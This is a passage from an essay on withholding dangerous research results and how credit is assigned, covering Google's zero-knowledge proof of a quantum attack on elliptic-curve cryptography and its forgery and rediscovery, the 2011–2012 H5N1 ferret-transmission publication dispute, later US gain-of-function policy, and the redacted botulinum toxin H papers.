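The proof covers a single point addition. Going from there to the full attack relies on standard published techniques, and *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, by the cryptography consultancy Symbolic Software, points out that the proof would not catch a mistake in that step. The firm also wanted a fuller account of how errors build up over 28 additions. If each addition were wrong 1% of the time and the errors simply added up, the attack could fail up to 28% of the time, but it would still be a threat.

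The estimate of half a million physical qubits isn't part of the proof either. It assumes that engineers can keep error rates as low on a machine that size as they have on small ones.

Symbolic Software complains more broadly that other researchers can verify the claim but can't examine, improve or learn from the circuit. It trusts Google but worries about what happens if "trust the proof" becomes normal and less careful groups rely on it. That policy worry seems right to me, though it is less of a problem for this result, which used familiar methods and which others could try to reproduce.

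### The forged proof

In April the security company Trail of Bits published a proof that seemed to beat Google's. According to Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, the proof was for a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. That is impossible, but Google's software accepted the proof.

Keegan Ryan and colleagues had found two bugs in the program that tested the circuits. The program didn't check that the secret file was well formed, so an invalid code could make it perform a Toffoli gate without counting it. It also let a circuit use the same qubit as both the input and the output of a gate, which resets the qubit to zero. Real quantum gates can't erase information like this because they have to be reversible. Ryan could therefore write something close to ordinary software and pass it off as a quantum circuit. His first working version used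 113 qubits too many, which he removed through legitimate optimisation, partly based on a method from 2003. The final circuit actually used almost six million Toffoli gates.

Google fixed the bugs, and Trail of Bits says they didn't affect the scientific claims. But the forgery was obvious only because Ryan claimed zero gates. If he had claimed 1,100 qubits and two million gates, he would have seemed to have overtaken Google. For about two weeks, a dishonest researcher could have used the same bugs to claim credit for a discovery that didn't exist.

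Trail of Bits concludes that a zero-knowledge proof moves trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and proof software. Ryan could find the bugs because Google had published the testing program with good documentation. A group that also kept its testing program secret would be asking for much more trust.

### The rediscovery

On 1 June, 63 days after the announcement, the French researcher André Schrottenloher published circuits that need almost the same resources as Google's. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) describes the design in full and links to the code.

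| Design | Logical qubits, one addition | Toffoli gates, one addition | Toffoli gates, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 81 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | 72 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 64 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 58 million |

He got the main idea from a paper that members of the Google team had published in autumn 2025 on a different quantum algorithm. Adding two points involves division, and earlier circuits divided using Euclid's algorithm, which meant keeping track of several large numbers at once. The 2025 paper showed how to run Euclid's algorithm on one pair of numbers, record only the choice made at each step, and replay those choices on a second pair. This saves qubits and avoids some multiplications.

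Gidney says the team knew that anyone who read its earlier papers could "put two and two together", and didn't expect the secret to last the year. Others guessed the general approach almost at once. Marcel Tiepelt wrote on 2 April in a mailing-list discussion, *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), that the results were "not so surprising" and probably used optimisations similar to those in an open paper on RSA.

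Bischoff wrote in *Scientific American* (*Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*) that the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days. That is too harsh, because Ryan's forgery in April exposed bugs in the proof but revealed nothing about Google's circuits.

Open designs soon surpassed both teams' results. In September, *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), a paper about an open contest to improve the circuits, reported a point addition with 1,162 qubits and about 1.68 million Toffoli gates. In October, Ivezic's *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (2026) described one that needs 893 qubits. For the full attack, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cites designs with 25 to 28 million gates, well under half of Google's lowest figure.

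### Gidney's case for publishing openly

On the day Schrottenloher's paper came out, Gidney congratulated him and explained why he now thought the team should simply have published. He gave three reasons that would apply even if nobody could have found the method in the team's old papers.

Announcing a secret draws attention to it. Gidney thinks wide publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred, because quantum computing is a tiny field. Knowing that a solution exists also helps people find it. He mentions George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Criminals and governments also learn from the announcement whom to threaten. Gidney says it would be "idiotic" to publish such a proof if quantum computers could already run the attack.

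The dates fit his first two points. The paper with the key idea had been public for at least four months before the announcement, and nobody had published a matching attack on elliptic curves. One appeared two months after the announcement. But this is a single case, and the field was already active. A Chinese group posted a new method for the same division problem days after Google's paper, so it must have started earlier.

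These two points support silence as much as openness. Publishing the circuits in March would have given them to everyone 63 days sooner. Saying nothing would have kept them from attackers for the longest time, but defenders would have gone on relying on figures that were far too high. Rivals can learn what is achievable from any warning that includes a number, so the team announced what Bostrom calls an idea hazard even though it withheld the circuits, which are a data hazard.

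The better argument for openness is that the secrecy protected little. Nobody can run the attack today, and replacing the cryptography will take years. Google aims to finish by 2029, so a two-month secret covers a small part of the dangerous period. Open circuits gave defenders figures that anyone could check and improve, which Symbolic Software had asked for. Gidney's third point further narrows the case for secrecy, since the danger has to be close enough to justify hiding the method but far enough away that nobody would attack whoever had it to get it.

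Google's reasons for publishing the resources the attack would need are much stronger. Symbolic Software thought the evidence wasn't conclusive, but it still advised all its clients to build new systems with post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. A secret might also have lasted longer if earlier papers had contained no clues to it, though Gidney doubts it. He was giving his own view, and Google had urged other teams to copy the approach only two months earlier.

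Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had early notice of the result, compared it to nuclear fission. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* he recalled that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in 1940 how much uranium-235 a chain reaction needs and didn't publish the answer. The comparison suggests a different policy from Google's, because Frisch and Peierls kept the number itself secret. They also had a government to tell, whereas Google needed to warn millions of cryptocurrency owners.

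Anthropic tried another approach that November, when it found a quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. It sent the results to several cryptographers on 16 November. On 30 November, as the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), they published *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They could read the mathematics and explain what it meant, and they reported that breaking the current standards this way would take vastly more computation than older attacks. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) records that Anthropic then released the paper. Keeping the results confidential was difficult even for two weeks. Rumours spread, DeBono guessed the title, and Aaronson received a good deal of abuse after confirming on his blog that he had heard something. Aaronson said he didn't understand why Anthropic hadn't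 released the paper once the rumours began, since there was no immediate danger.

### Who got the credit

Gidney lost less than a scooped researcher usually does. In his abstract, Schrottenloher credits Babbush and colleagues with reducing the resources the attack needs by a factor of two to three, and says his own circuits give similar results. He also cites the team's 2025 paper for the main idea. The value of a dated claim depends on whether other people honour it, and Schrottenloher did. If the team releases its circuits, anyone can compare them with the published hashes to confirm that they are the ones it had at the time.

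Schrottenloher got credit for the first circuits this efficient that other people could use. That may be worth more in the long run, because researchers can build on his code but not on a hash. Trail of Bits notes that the papers with the most impact usually make replication easy. It is too soon to tell from citation counts how the credit will be divided. Ryan also got credit, through a widely read article and Gidney's public congratulations for finding the bugs.

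The team's prestige came from the attack, and withholding the details added very little. *Scientific American* introduced Bischoff's article by saying the secrecy had "backfired", and Ivezic praised Gidney mainly for trying something new and being candid about how it went. Babbush and colleagues observe that their field considers improving quantum attacks prestigious but often treats discussing the consequences as taboo.

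It was also an easy test, because Google's quantum group was already famous and Gidney had published a string of similar results. Most people would probably have believed the numbers without a proof. A zero-knowledge proof ought to help an unknown researcher more, since a stranger's proof is as easy to check as Google's. Leo Szilard, by contrast, had to persuade colleagues who doubted his motives. But zero-knowledge proofs work only for claims that a computer can test, such as a circuit, a software exploit or a piece of mathematics. A virologist who has made a more contagious virus has to show what it does in living animals, and no program can confirm that from a hidden file.

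## H5N1 bird flu, 2011–2012: redaction proposed and reversed

In 2011 two teams of virologists separately made viruses, based on H5N1 bird flu, that could spread through the air between ferrets. A US government advisory board recommended that they publish without the details needed to repeat the work. About three months later the board reversed itself, and *Nature* and *Science* then published the two papers in full. This is probably the best-known dispute over redaction in biology.

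### What the two teams reported

Gain-of-function research alters a microbe so that it gains an ability, such as spreading more easily, causing worse disease or infecting a new species. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* says the research is usually done to predict how viruses will evolve and to prepare vaccines and other defences. The controversy is over experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people. Redaction can help stop someone from following the published instructions to make such a pathogen on purpose, but it cannot help with the other danger, that an altered virus escapes from the laboratory.

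H5N1 began infecting people in China in 1997, when 18 people caught it and six died. By May 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 604 human cases, of which 357 (59%) were fatal. The true death rate is probably lower, since doctors are less likely to test people with mild illness. Nearly everyone who caught the virus had been close to infected poultry, and it rarely passed from one person to another. In *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a report for the US Congress, Gottron and Shea (2012) explain that nobody knew whether the virus could ever spread easily between people.

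Two teams with American government funding, Ron Fouchier's at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, set out to learn what would make H5N1 more contagious. They used ferrets as stand-ins for people. The teams used different methods, but each produced a virus that passed between ferrets in separate cages.

Both viruses were less frightening than that sounds. Kawaoka's didn't kill the ferrets, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. Fouchier's spread less easily than ordinary seasonal flu and caused milder disease. When Fouchier's paper, *Airborne transmission of influenza A/H5N1 virus between ferrets* (Herfst, Schrauwen and colleagues, 2012), finally came out, it reported that his virus also responded to the antiviral drug oseltamivir. But much of this was unclear to outsiders at first.

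Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and Lewis and colleagues date the controversy to that talk. The scientists in the audience therefore knew that H5N1 could be made transmissible between mammals before anyone in government considered redaction.

### The board's two decisions

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) is a panel of experts in biology, law, security and other fields that advises the US government. It reviewed both manuscripts in October 2011 and concluded that publishing them in full would do more harm than good. In December the Department of Health and Human Services sent the authors and journals the board's recommendation to publish the general conclusions, leave out the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments, and say more about the work's benefits and safety precautions.

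Although the department had funded the research, it had no authority over publishers and could only ask the journals to redact the papers. Gottron and Shea mention an earlier failed attempt to sway a journal. Intervening was also harder because each paper had gone to a journal in another country. Kawaoka had sent his American research to *Nature*, in Britain, and Fouchier had sent his Dutch research to *Science*, in the United States. Both journals chose to hold the papers during the debate.

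In February 2012 the WHO brought together a small group of influenza and public health experts, who disagreed with the board. They thought the benefits of full publication outweighed the risks, as long as the public got a proper explanation of the work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both teams, then asked them for revised manuscripts and sent the revisions back to the board.

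The board met on 29 and 30 March and unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after some further clarification. *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (Collins, 2012) gave two reasons for publication. The information would help people watching for dangerous flu strains, and it did not appear to enable direct misuse. Kawaoka's paper appeared on 2 May and Fouchier's on 22 June.

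Gottron and Shea report that the board based its reversal on new information in the revised papers, unpublished data on the spread of the disease, and a classified security briefing. The board also considered how withholding the work would affect influenza research, pandemic preparations and international relations, but didn't say how much weight it gave any of these. Outsiders could eventually read the revised papers but not the briefing, so they had no good way to judge whether the board had been too cautious in December or too easily persuaded in March. Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed the decision on Fouchier's paper, wrote to the NIH that a flawed process had produced flawed decisions. The NIH disputed this in its reply.

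### Who would have seen the missing details?

The board wanted the details to go only to the health officials and flu researchers who needed them, and it urged the government to set up a secure way to share them quickly. The department promised to work on one, but within a few months it was clear that nobody knew how to do it.

One legal difficulty was that American policy had no category between classified and unrestricted for a paper that only approved readers could see in full. The WHO group found further obstacles in other countries' laws and in an international agreement, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Under the Framework, countries that supply flu samples are supposed to share in the benefits of research on them. A country that was refused the results of research on its samples might reasonably stop sending them, and health agencies need those samples to track the virus.

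Another difficulty was that many people had a claim to the details. H5N1 had infected people in at least 15 countries, and laboratories near the outbreaks were the most likely to see a dangerous change first. Suppose 100 laboratories received the information and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Sharing with only five trusted laboratories would lower that chance to about 5%, but it would leave out most of the people the sharing was meant to help.

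Gregory Breit had managed something similar in 1940 by letting a limited number of physicists read the sealed papers on uranium. But those physicists mostly worked in one country, knew each other, and were preparing for a war, whereas flu surveillance depends on governments that don't trust each other much.

*Nature*'s editors commissioned their own assessment of risks and benefits, which favoured full publication. They then announced that they would not consider redacting key details or restricting access to them in future. A virologist who wanted to publish part of a dangerous result and still get full credit could therefore no longer use *Nature*, one of the two or three journals that matter most. The discoverers of a new botulinum toxin still tried redaction elsewhere the following year.

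### The arguments on each side

Paul Keim, the board's acting chairman, and his colleagues argued that a pandemic of deadly, contagious H5N1 could be worse than the 1918 pandemic, whose virus killed a smaller share of the people it infected. They considered even a small chance that someone would use the published methods to make such a virus too great a risk. They also argued that the public could learn the main lesson, that H5N1 might become contagious, without those methods.

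The critics replied that the recipe was useful. Fouchier's mutations had all turned up in natural bird flu viruses, though never all in one strain. If scientists knew what to look for, they might get some warning that a natural strain was becoming dangerous. Keim answered, in Gottron and Shea's summary, that existing surveillance wasn't good enough to do this, and that people looking for a short list of mutations could miss others with the same effect. Kawaoka partly agreed, saying of surveillance for mutations that "it is more important to scan for the traits they bestow" than to watch for particular ones. This makes the exact list somewhat less valuable to defenders, although they still need some way to learn which traits matter.

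Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, argued that the research should be public and that a virus adapted to ferrets may behave quite differently in people. He was right about ferrets, but a virus that is mild in ferrets could also turn out to be severe in people. A better argument for publication is that repeating the work would have required considerable skill and knowledge that no paper contains. That is a reason to think the risk was small in 2012, but it is less reassuring over the long term, because laboratory techniques get easier and a published paper remains available.

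The critics also worried that withholding the papers would hurt preparedness. Gottron and Shea cite Robert Webster, a veteran influenza researcher, who argued that governments might spend too little on vaccines if they believed H5N1 couldn't spread between mammals. However, the board had always meant to publish the general finding, so this is an argument against suppressing the papers but only a weak one against redacting them.

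Collins and the board's majority seem to have been right about Kawaoka's paper, since even the members who dissented on Fouchier's agreed with them. But a third of the board still voted against publishing Fouchier's paper in full after hearing the classified briefing, so it would be a mistake to describe the episode, as people sometimes do, as a false alarm that the experts cleared up once they had read the papers properly.

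### The pause

In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers from around the world, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced in a letter in *Nature* that they would pause H5N1 experiments that could make the virus spread more easily among mammals. The pause was meant to last 60 days and give governments time to discuss the work. It stretched to more than eight months, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, and the researchers formally ended it only in January 2013.

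American officials welcomed the pause. The health department said government agencies that conducted or funded such research would also observe it, which left researchers who depended on American grants with much less choice about taking part. Some experts compared the pause to the 1970s moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which had ended with agreed safety rules.

Kawaoka had agreed rather reluctantly to stop for a while, but he didn't think the work was wrong. A week after the announcement, Luiggi's *H5N1 Researcher Speaks Out* reported Kawaoka's argument that scientists should go on studying how such viruses spread.

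The pause avoided most of the problems that had defeated Leo Szilard's plan in 1939. Frédéric Joliot had refused to withhold his results partly because he suspected that his rivals would publish theirs. In 2012 the leading rivals all signed the same public letter, so anyone who broke the agreement would have been easy to spot, and nobody fell behind by keeping to it. The pause also did unusually little harm to the two people at the centre of the dispute, who had already finished and written up their experiments. A young researcher in the middle of a doctorate on H5N1 transmission had more to lose from a year's delay, and probably had no say in whether to sign.

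### What happened to their credit

The delay did not harm either paper. Fouchier's H5N1 paper had 1,416 citations by February 2024, according to Exaly's publication index *Ron A M Fouchier* (2024). It was the ninth most cited of his 455 papers, which had averaged about 148 citations each.

| Subject of the paper | Journal and year | Citations by February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| H5N1 spreading through the air between ferrets | *Science*, 2012 | 1,416 |
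| The 2009 pandemic flu virus in ferrets | *Science*, 2009 | 544 |
| A follow-up study of airborne H5N1 | *Cell*, 2014 | 237 |
| H7N9, another bird flu virus, in ferrets | *Nature*, 2013 | 182 |
| A new coronavirus found in a patient in Saudi Arabia | *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2012 | 4,688 |

The H5N1 paper was cited much more than the other ferret studies, but these figures can't show that the controversy was the reason. The paper was also one of the first two to answer an important question, and early answers tend to get more citations than follow-ups. The paper in the last row, which came out the same year with no comparable fight over publication, got more than three times as many citations as the H5N1 paper. According to Clarivate, the most cited flu paper of the decade as of April 2018 was a report of people infected with H7N9 in a natural outbreak, not either of the H5N1 papers.

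By April 2024, Kawaoka's paper, *Experimental adaptation of an influenza H5 HA confers respiratory droplet transmission* (Imai, Watanabe and colleagues, 2012), had the fourth-highest online attention score among 991 *Nature* papers of about the same age. Online attention isn't the same as scientific credit. Of the X users who shared the paper, 84% were members of the public and 9% were scientists. But 1,059 people had saved it in Mendeley, a program researchers use to organise their reading.

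Fouchier's and Kawaoka's careers went on much as before. Fouchier kept publishing in *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, and the US National Academy of Sciences elected Kawaoka a foreign associate in 2013. This suggests that their colleagues didn't hold the H5N1 work against them. It would be wrong to treat such honours as prizes for that work, because they reward a whole career and both men were eminent before 2011.

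The people who called for restraint also did well enough. Thomas Inglesby argued in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that this was "a rare time for restraint in science." The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and his colleagues published an article on the safety of such research in the same issue of *Science* as Fouchier's paper, and journalists were still asking Lipsitch about pathogen policy in 2026. Osterholm's research centre, CIDRAP, has a podcast named after him.

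But these scientists got credit for publishing papers about restraint, and none of them had to withhold a finished H5N1 result of their own. A proper test would need to include virologists who thought of making H5N1 airborne before 2011 and decided against it. There may have been several, but no one knows who they are because they have no paper to cite.

Fouchier and Kawaoka accepted a delay of several months at the request of a government that couldn't compel them, but they lost little by it. Everyone in the field already knew what they had found, and because the journals held both papers, neither man could overtake the other by much. Under redaction they would still have had a dated paper in a leading journal, but other laboratories would have found it harder to repeat and build on the work. The credit they could earn from that later work would have depended on the sharing scheme that nobody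 managed to design.

### American policy since 2012

In March 2012 the US government responded by telling agencies to review the research they funded for dual-use risks, and in 2014 it gave universities similar duties. In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function studies on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It also asked researchers who already had funding for such studies to stop voluntarily. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a special review for research that might create a pandemic pathogen.

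In 2024 the government combined these rules into one policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but it never came into force. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order calling for a revised or new policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also introduced penalties. According to Mondaq's summary, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, these include immediate loss of funding and up to five years without federal life science grants, and a scientist's violation could also count against the employer.

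The replacement took more than 14 months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition. The ban applies to work that could seriously harm society and that has, or is substantially likely to have, one of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and bringing back an extinct one. Making a bird flu virus spread between mammals would be an obvious candidate for the ban.

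Scientists must now assess their own projects and declare in writing whether each one might qualify. If it might, an independent federal body reviews it before the scientists receive any money. Each year, that body can also randomly check up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists said their work was safe. Anyone whose funded research unexpectedly qualifies has to stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

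None of this rewards restraint. A scientist who notices that an experiment has become dangerous, stops it and reports it avoids a penalty but may lose the project, and the policy doesn't compensate for the lost work. Szilard had wanted a fund for young physicists in that position, and inventors under a secrecy order could at least legally claim compensation, however little they got. A virologist has neither and could easily conclude that it's safest to work on something else. The government may want that for the most dangerous experiments, but the seven categories are broad.

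Many scientists think the new US rules on high-risk pathogen research are too broad. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should pay for safer facilities and better training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research" that helps prevent and treat disease. Even Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. His remarks appear in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, which also reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would stay suspended. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

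The policy places very few demands on publication, the subject of the 2012 dispute. Authors should describe their precautions if a journal asks, and editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual. Some grant holders may also have to warn a journal before submitting a paper. The government has shifted its effort to the stage before an experiment begins, which makes sense given how hard it was to contain the H5N1 results once they existed.

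Under the new policy, a team that proposes borderline work has to file a plan showing how it will change its experiments to keep them from becoming dangerous. These plans could also help a prize or promotion committee tell a virologist who gave up a risky experiment from one who never thought of it. At present only the university and the government see them. The review body will publish an annual report on its recommendations, but it has to leave out anything sensitive, and the policy doesn't require it to name the scientists who chose a safer experiment.

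## Botulinum toxin H, 2013–2015: a redacted paper and a disputed claim

In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on a new botulinum toxin and left out the toxin's genetic sequence. A US advisory board had proposed this kind of redaction for the H5N1 papers and then changed its mind. The discoverers, at the California Department of Public Health, reported that no existing antitoxin stopped the toxin. Other laboratories could not test this until 2014. When they did, they found that the antitoxin in the US emergency stockpile worked against the toxin.

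### Why a new type mattered

*Clostridium botulinum* bacteria make botulinum toxin, the most poisonous substance known. It paralyses people by blocking the signals from their nerves, and the illness, botulism, can kill. Doctors treat it with antitoxins, antibodies that bind to the toxin and disable it. Scientists classify the toxins by which antitoxin neutralises them. By 1970 they had found seven types, A to G, and the US government later stockpiled antitoxins against all of them in case of an attack. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had tried to release the toxin in Tokyo in the 1990s. None of the stockpiled antitoxins would neutralise an eighth type, so doctors would have no antitoxin to give.

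Stephen Arnon, who ran California's infant botulism programme, and his colleague Jason Barash found that bacteria from a baby who had survived botulism made two toxins, a lot of type B and a smaller amount of something else. Researchers normally identify a toxin by giving it to mice together with an antitoxin and seeing whether they live. Barash and Arnon (2013) reported in *A Novel Strain of Clostridium botulinum* that the second toxin resisted all seven antitoxins supplied by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), several combinations of them, and a seven-way product from the US Army. They called it type H. Dover, Barash and colleagues (2014) wrote in the companion paper, *Molecular characterization of a novel botulinum neurotoxin type H gene*, that the toxin's gene differed substantially from the seven known ones.

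### The journal's exception

The journal normally makes authors deposit genetic sequences in a public database. Arnon asked to leave this one out because someone might use it to make the toxin before an antitoxin existed. The editors agreed and planned to add the sequence once there was one. In WKNO's *Why Scientists Held Back Details On A Unique Botulinum Toxin* (2013), David Hooper, one of the editors, explained that the finding was too important to delay publishing.

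In Scientific American's *Researchers Keep Mum on Botulism Discovery*, Ron Fouchier, whose own H5N1 paper had nearly been redacted, asked, "Why not wait another two months until you have the antisera?" Gilberto Chavez of the California department answered that even partial publication would help doctors diagnose and treat botulism, and would speed up work on an antitoxin.

Two months was optimistic, because Hooper couldn't say when an antitoxin would be ready, and one of the journal's reviewers had suggested waiting a year or two. The reviewer reached much the same conclusion as Fouchier. According to NPR (2014), the American public radio network, the reviewer agreed that releasing the sequence immediately was too risky but thought the paper had little value without it, and urged the authors to publish nothing until they could publish in full.

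Waiting would also have been less risky for these researchers than for most scientists. They had the only known sample, so a rival could hardly publish first unless another patient turned up with the same strain. Waiting would have delayed the warning, which was a real drawback, although Fouchier pointed out that other laboratories couldn't use the redacted papers to recognise the strain. Andreas Rummel, a toxin researcher at Hannover Medical School, later said that even part of the sequence would have improved diagnostic tests worldwide.

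### Praise came first

David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist on the government's biosecurity advisory board, had advised the editors on the decision and publicly applauded the authors. In CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, he and Hooper said they knew of no earlier case of life scientists voluntarily withholding findings for security reasons. But Relman warned that the secrecy could only be temporary, and that research would suffer if scientists withheld data casually or often.

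On 31 December, Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) added to the praise in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research*. They commended the toxin paper's authors and the journal for "prudence and responsibility" and hoped they had set a precedent. This was a strong endorsement of a biologist's restraint. All six signatories were current or former members of the advisory board, according to CIDRAP's *Biosecurity experts laud withholding of data on new toxin*.

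The six also asked who counts as a responsible scientist, who may see the sequence, who will preserve it, and when the secrecy will end. They added that they knew of no formal check of the redacted papers against export control rules, which they said had blocked redaction of the H5N1 papers. The journal had no firm answers. Asked whether people developing countermeasures would get the data, Hooper said, "That was our understanding, yes."

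The redaction also brought publicity. PRI (2016) attributes the national headlines to the withheld sequence, though a new type of the world's deadliest poison, the first in 40 years, would probably have made the news anyway.

### Who could get the strain

The CDC first asked Arnon for the bacteria in 2011. In May 2012 he met officials from the CDC, the NIH, the Defense Department and the FBI. Leonard Smith, an Army scientist, recalls that everyone there from the government wanted the strain so they could test the stockpiled antitoxins and the vaccines in development. That September Michael Kurilla, who directed biodefence research at the NIH, wrote to Arnon that if the conversations stayed unproductive he would "simply declare defeat". The CDC received the strain in January 2014, three months after the papers came out.

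Outside researchers were refused too. Rummel asked by email, by phone and at a conference, and says Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin–Madison got neither the strain nor the sequence, although he had studied the toxin for 30 years and worked in a laboratory registered to handle the most tightly controlled agents.

Emails that NPR obtained suggest that Arnon sincerely feared misuse. He told the editors that hackers might try to steal the sequence, and that his team had deleted sensitive emails and kept the data off its hard drives. He also worried that anyone could demand the sequence under California's public records law, and encouraged the journal to write an editorial supporting him in case someone did. Smith, who describes himself as Arnon's friend, didn't know whether the fears were justified but respected his conviction.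 The department defended itself by saying that it rarely discovers anything that bears on national security and that, seeing no immediate threat, it chose to proceed carefully.

Although this is a decent reason to keep the sequence out of a public database, it does little to justify withholding the bacteria from the CDC for more than two years. The CDC had supplied antitoxins for the team's experiments and needed to know whether the country had a defence against the toxin.

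### Johnson's letter

In *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*, a letter to the journal, Johnson (2014) wrote that he was "dismayed" by the omission and doubted that type H existed. He argued that the strain made so much type B that it was very hard to tell which toxin had killed a mouse. He added that the team might not have confirmed that its antitoxins worked, and that something else in the culture could have been lethal. He also noted that a mixture of antitoxins A, B and F had protected mice in the team's study, which suggested to him a hybrid of types A and F.

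Any of these doubts might have been wrong. Johnson complained that he couldn't check them, although he had the equipment to purify and test the toxin.

The editors forwarded the letter to the California department, which chose not to reply, so the editors answered it themselves. They wrote that they had never meant to keep useful information from reputable scientists and had expected the authors to share the strain and the data. By then the papers had been out for months, and the editors had little leverage left.

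### Whom Korch spoke for

The journal's editorial had said that a committee from several branches of the US government had reviewed and approved the submission of the manuscripts. In May 2014 the journal published a correction from an official, *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* (Korch, 2014), which stated that the government had not seen the manuscripts, had no authority to approve or block them, and "did not recommend withholding the gene sequence".

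George Korch, a senior science adviser at the Department of Health and Human Services, described what "the US government" had done, but he formally wrote only on behalf of his department. It includes the CDC and the NIH, but not the Defense Department or the FBI, which had also met Arnon in 2012.

His account is still convincing because the people with most reason to dispute it agreed with it. The California department's director, Ron Chapman, admitted that his staff had wrongly told the media that the sequence was withheld at the request of federal agencies. Arnon told the editors that the government had made no such recommendation, and that a newspaper quotation in which he seemed to say otherwise was "bogus".

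In January 2013, Korch had written to Arnon that the government supported his submitting "any and all manuscripts" on the strain. Officials had backed publication, and the editors understandably mistook this for approval to publish with redactions. The mistake mattered because Hooper had said that the journal would have been uncomfortable redacting the papers without the agencies' opinions. The journal had taken no part in the consultations, so it couldn't easily tell what those opinions were.

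### The antitoxin that worked

Within a year of getting the strain, the CDC had found that the stockpiled antitoxin protected mice. Robert Tauxe of the CDC described the result in December 2014 in NPR's *Worries about unusual botulinum toxin prove unfounded* (2014), where he compared the toxin to the scissors on a Swiss Army knife. One part cuts a protein inside the nerve cell, and a larger part, the handle, is mainly what the immune system recognises. The new toxin had scissors like type F's and a handle very similar to type A's, so antibodies against type A could bind to it.

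The sequence became public the same month, 14 months after the redacted papers. Gonzalez-Escalona, Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues published it on 11 December 2014 in *Draft Genome Sequence of Bivalent Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060*. They had to sequence the bacteria again. Most of them worked for the Food and Drug Administration, which had consulted the CDC and knew that type A antitoxin seemed to work.

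The full study by the CDC and the University of Wisconsin followed in June 2015. As CIDRAP reported, Susan Maslanka and her colleagues tested antitoxins in mice and in cultured nerve cells. A combination of the type A and type B antitoxins blocked the strain's toxins completely, and so did the licensed antitoxin in the stockpile, which covers seven toxin types. Any combination that lacked either A or B failed. Since the B antitoxin neutralized the strain's ordinary type B toxin, the A antitoxin must have neutralized the supposed type H. The team concluded that the supposed type H was a variant of type A with a hybrid structure.

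Maslanka guessed that California had found the opposite because the older Army antitoxin was weaker than the product her team used. That wouldn't explain why the CDC's own antitoxins had also failed in California. A 2018 review, *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, reports that existing antitoxins neutralise the toxin, but much less efficiently than they neutralise the standard types. Barash and Arnon may therefore have mistaken real but partial resistance for complete resistance.

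The original reason for secrecy, that no treatment existed, was wrong, but the toxin was still unusual. Scientists have since renamed it FA or HA, and CDC's *Clinical Guidelines for Diagnosis and Treatment of Botulism, 2021* still list seven types of botulinum toxin.

### What the redaction did for credit

Within three months of publication, the California team had received credit in the form of two papers in a leading journal, national headlines and praise from six biosecurity experts, although no independent laboratory had yet worked with the strain. A claim this surprising ordinarily attracts attention and then attempts to replicate it. In this case, the redaction drew more attention to the claim while delaying attempts at replication.

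Researchers also earned credit for the corrections, including the people Arnon had turned away. Johnson co-authored the CDC–Wisconsin study, and Rummel co-authored the paper that released the sequence. Arnon's reputation rested mostly on other work. He led the infant botulism programme for his entire 45-year career, according to The Orinda News' *Remembering Stephen Arnon, Dedicated Public Health Physician* (2022), and Heluna Health's *A Tribute To Dr. Stephen Arnon* credits him with discovering an effective treatment. This evidence doesn't show whether the dispute hurt him.

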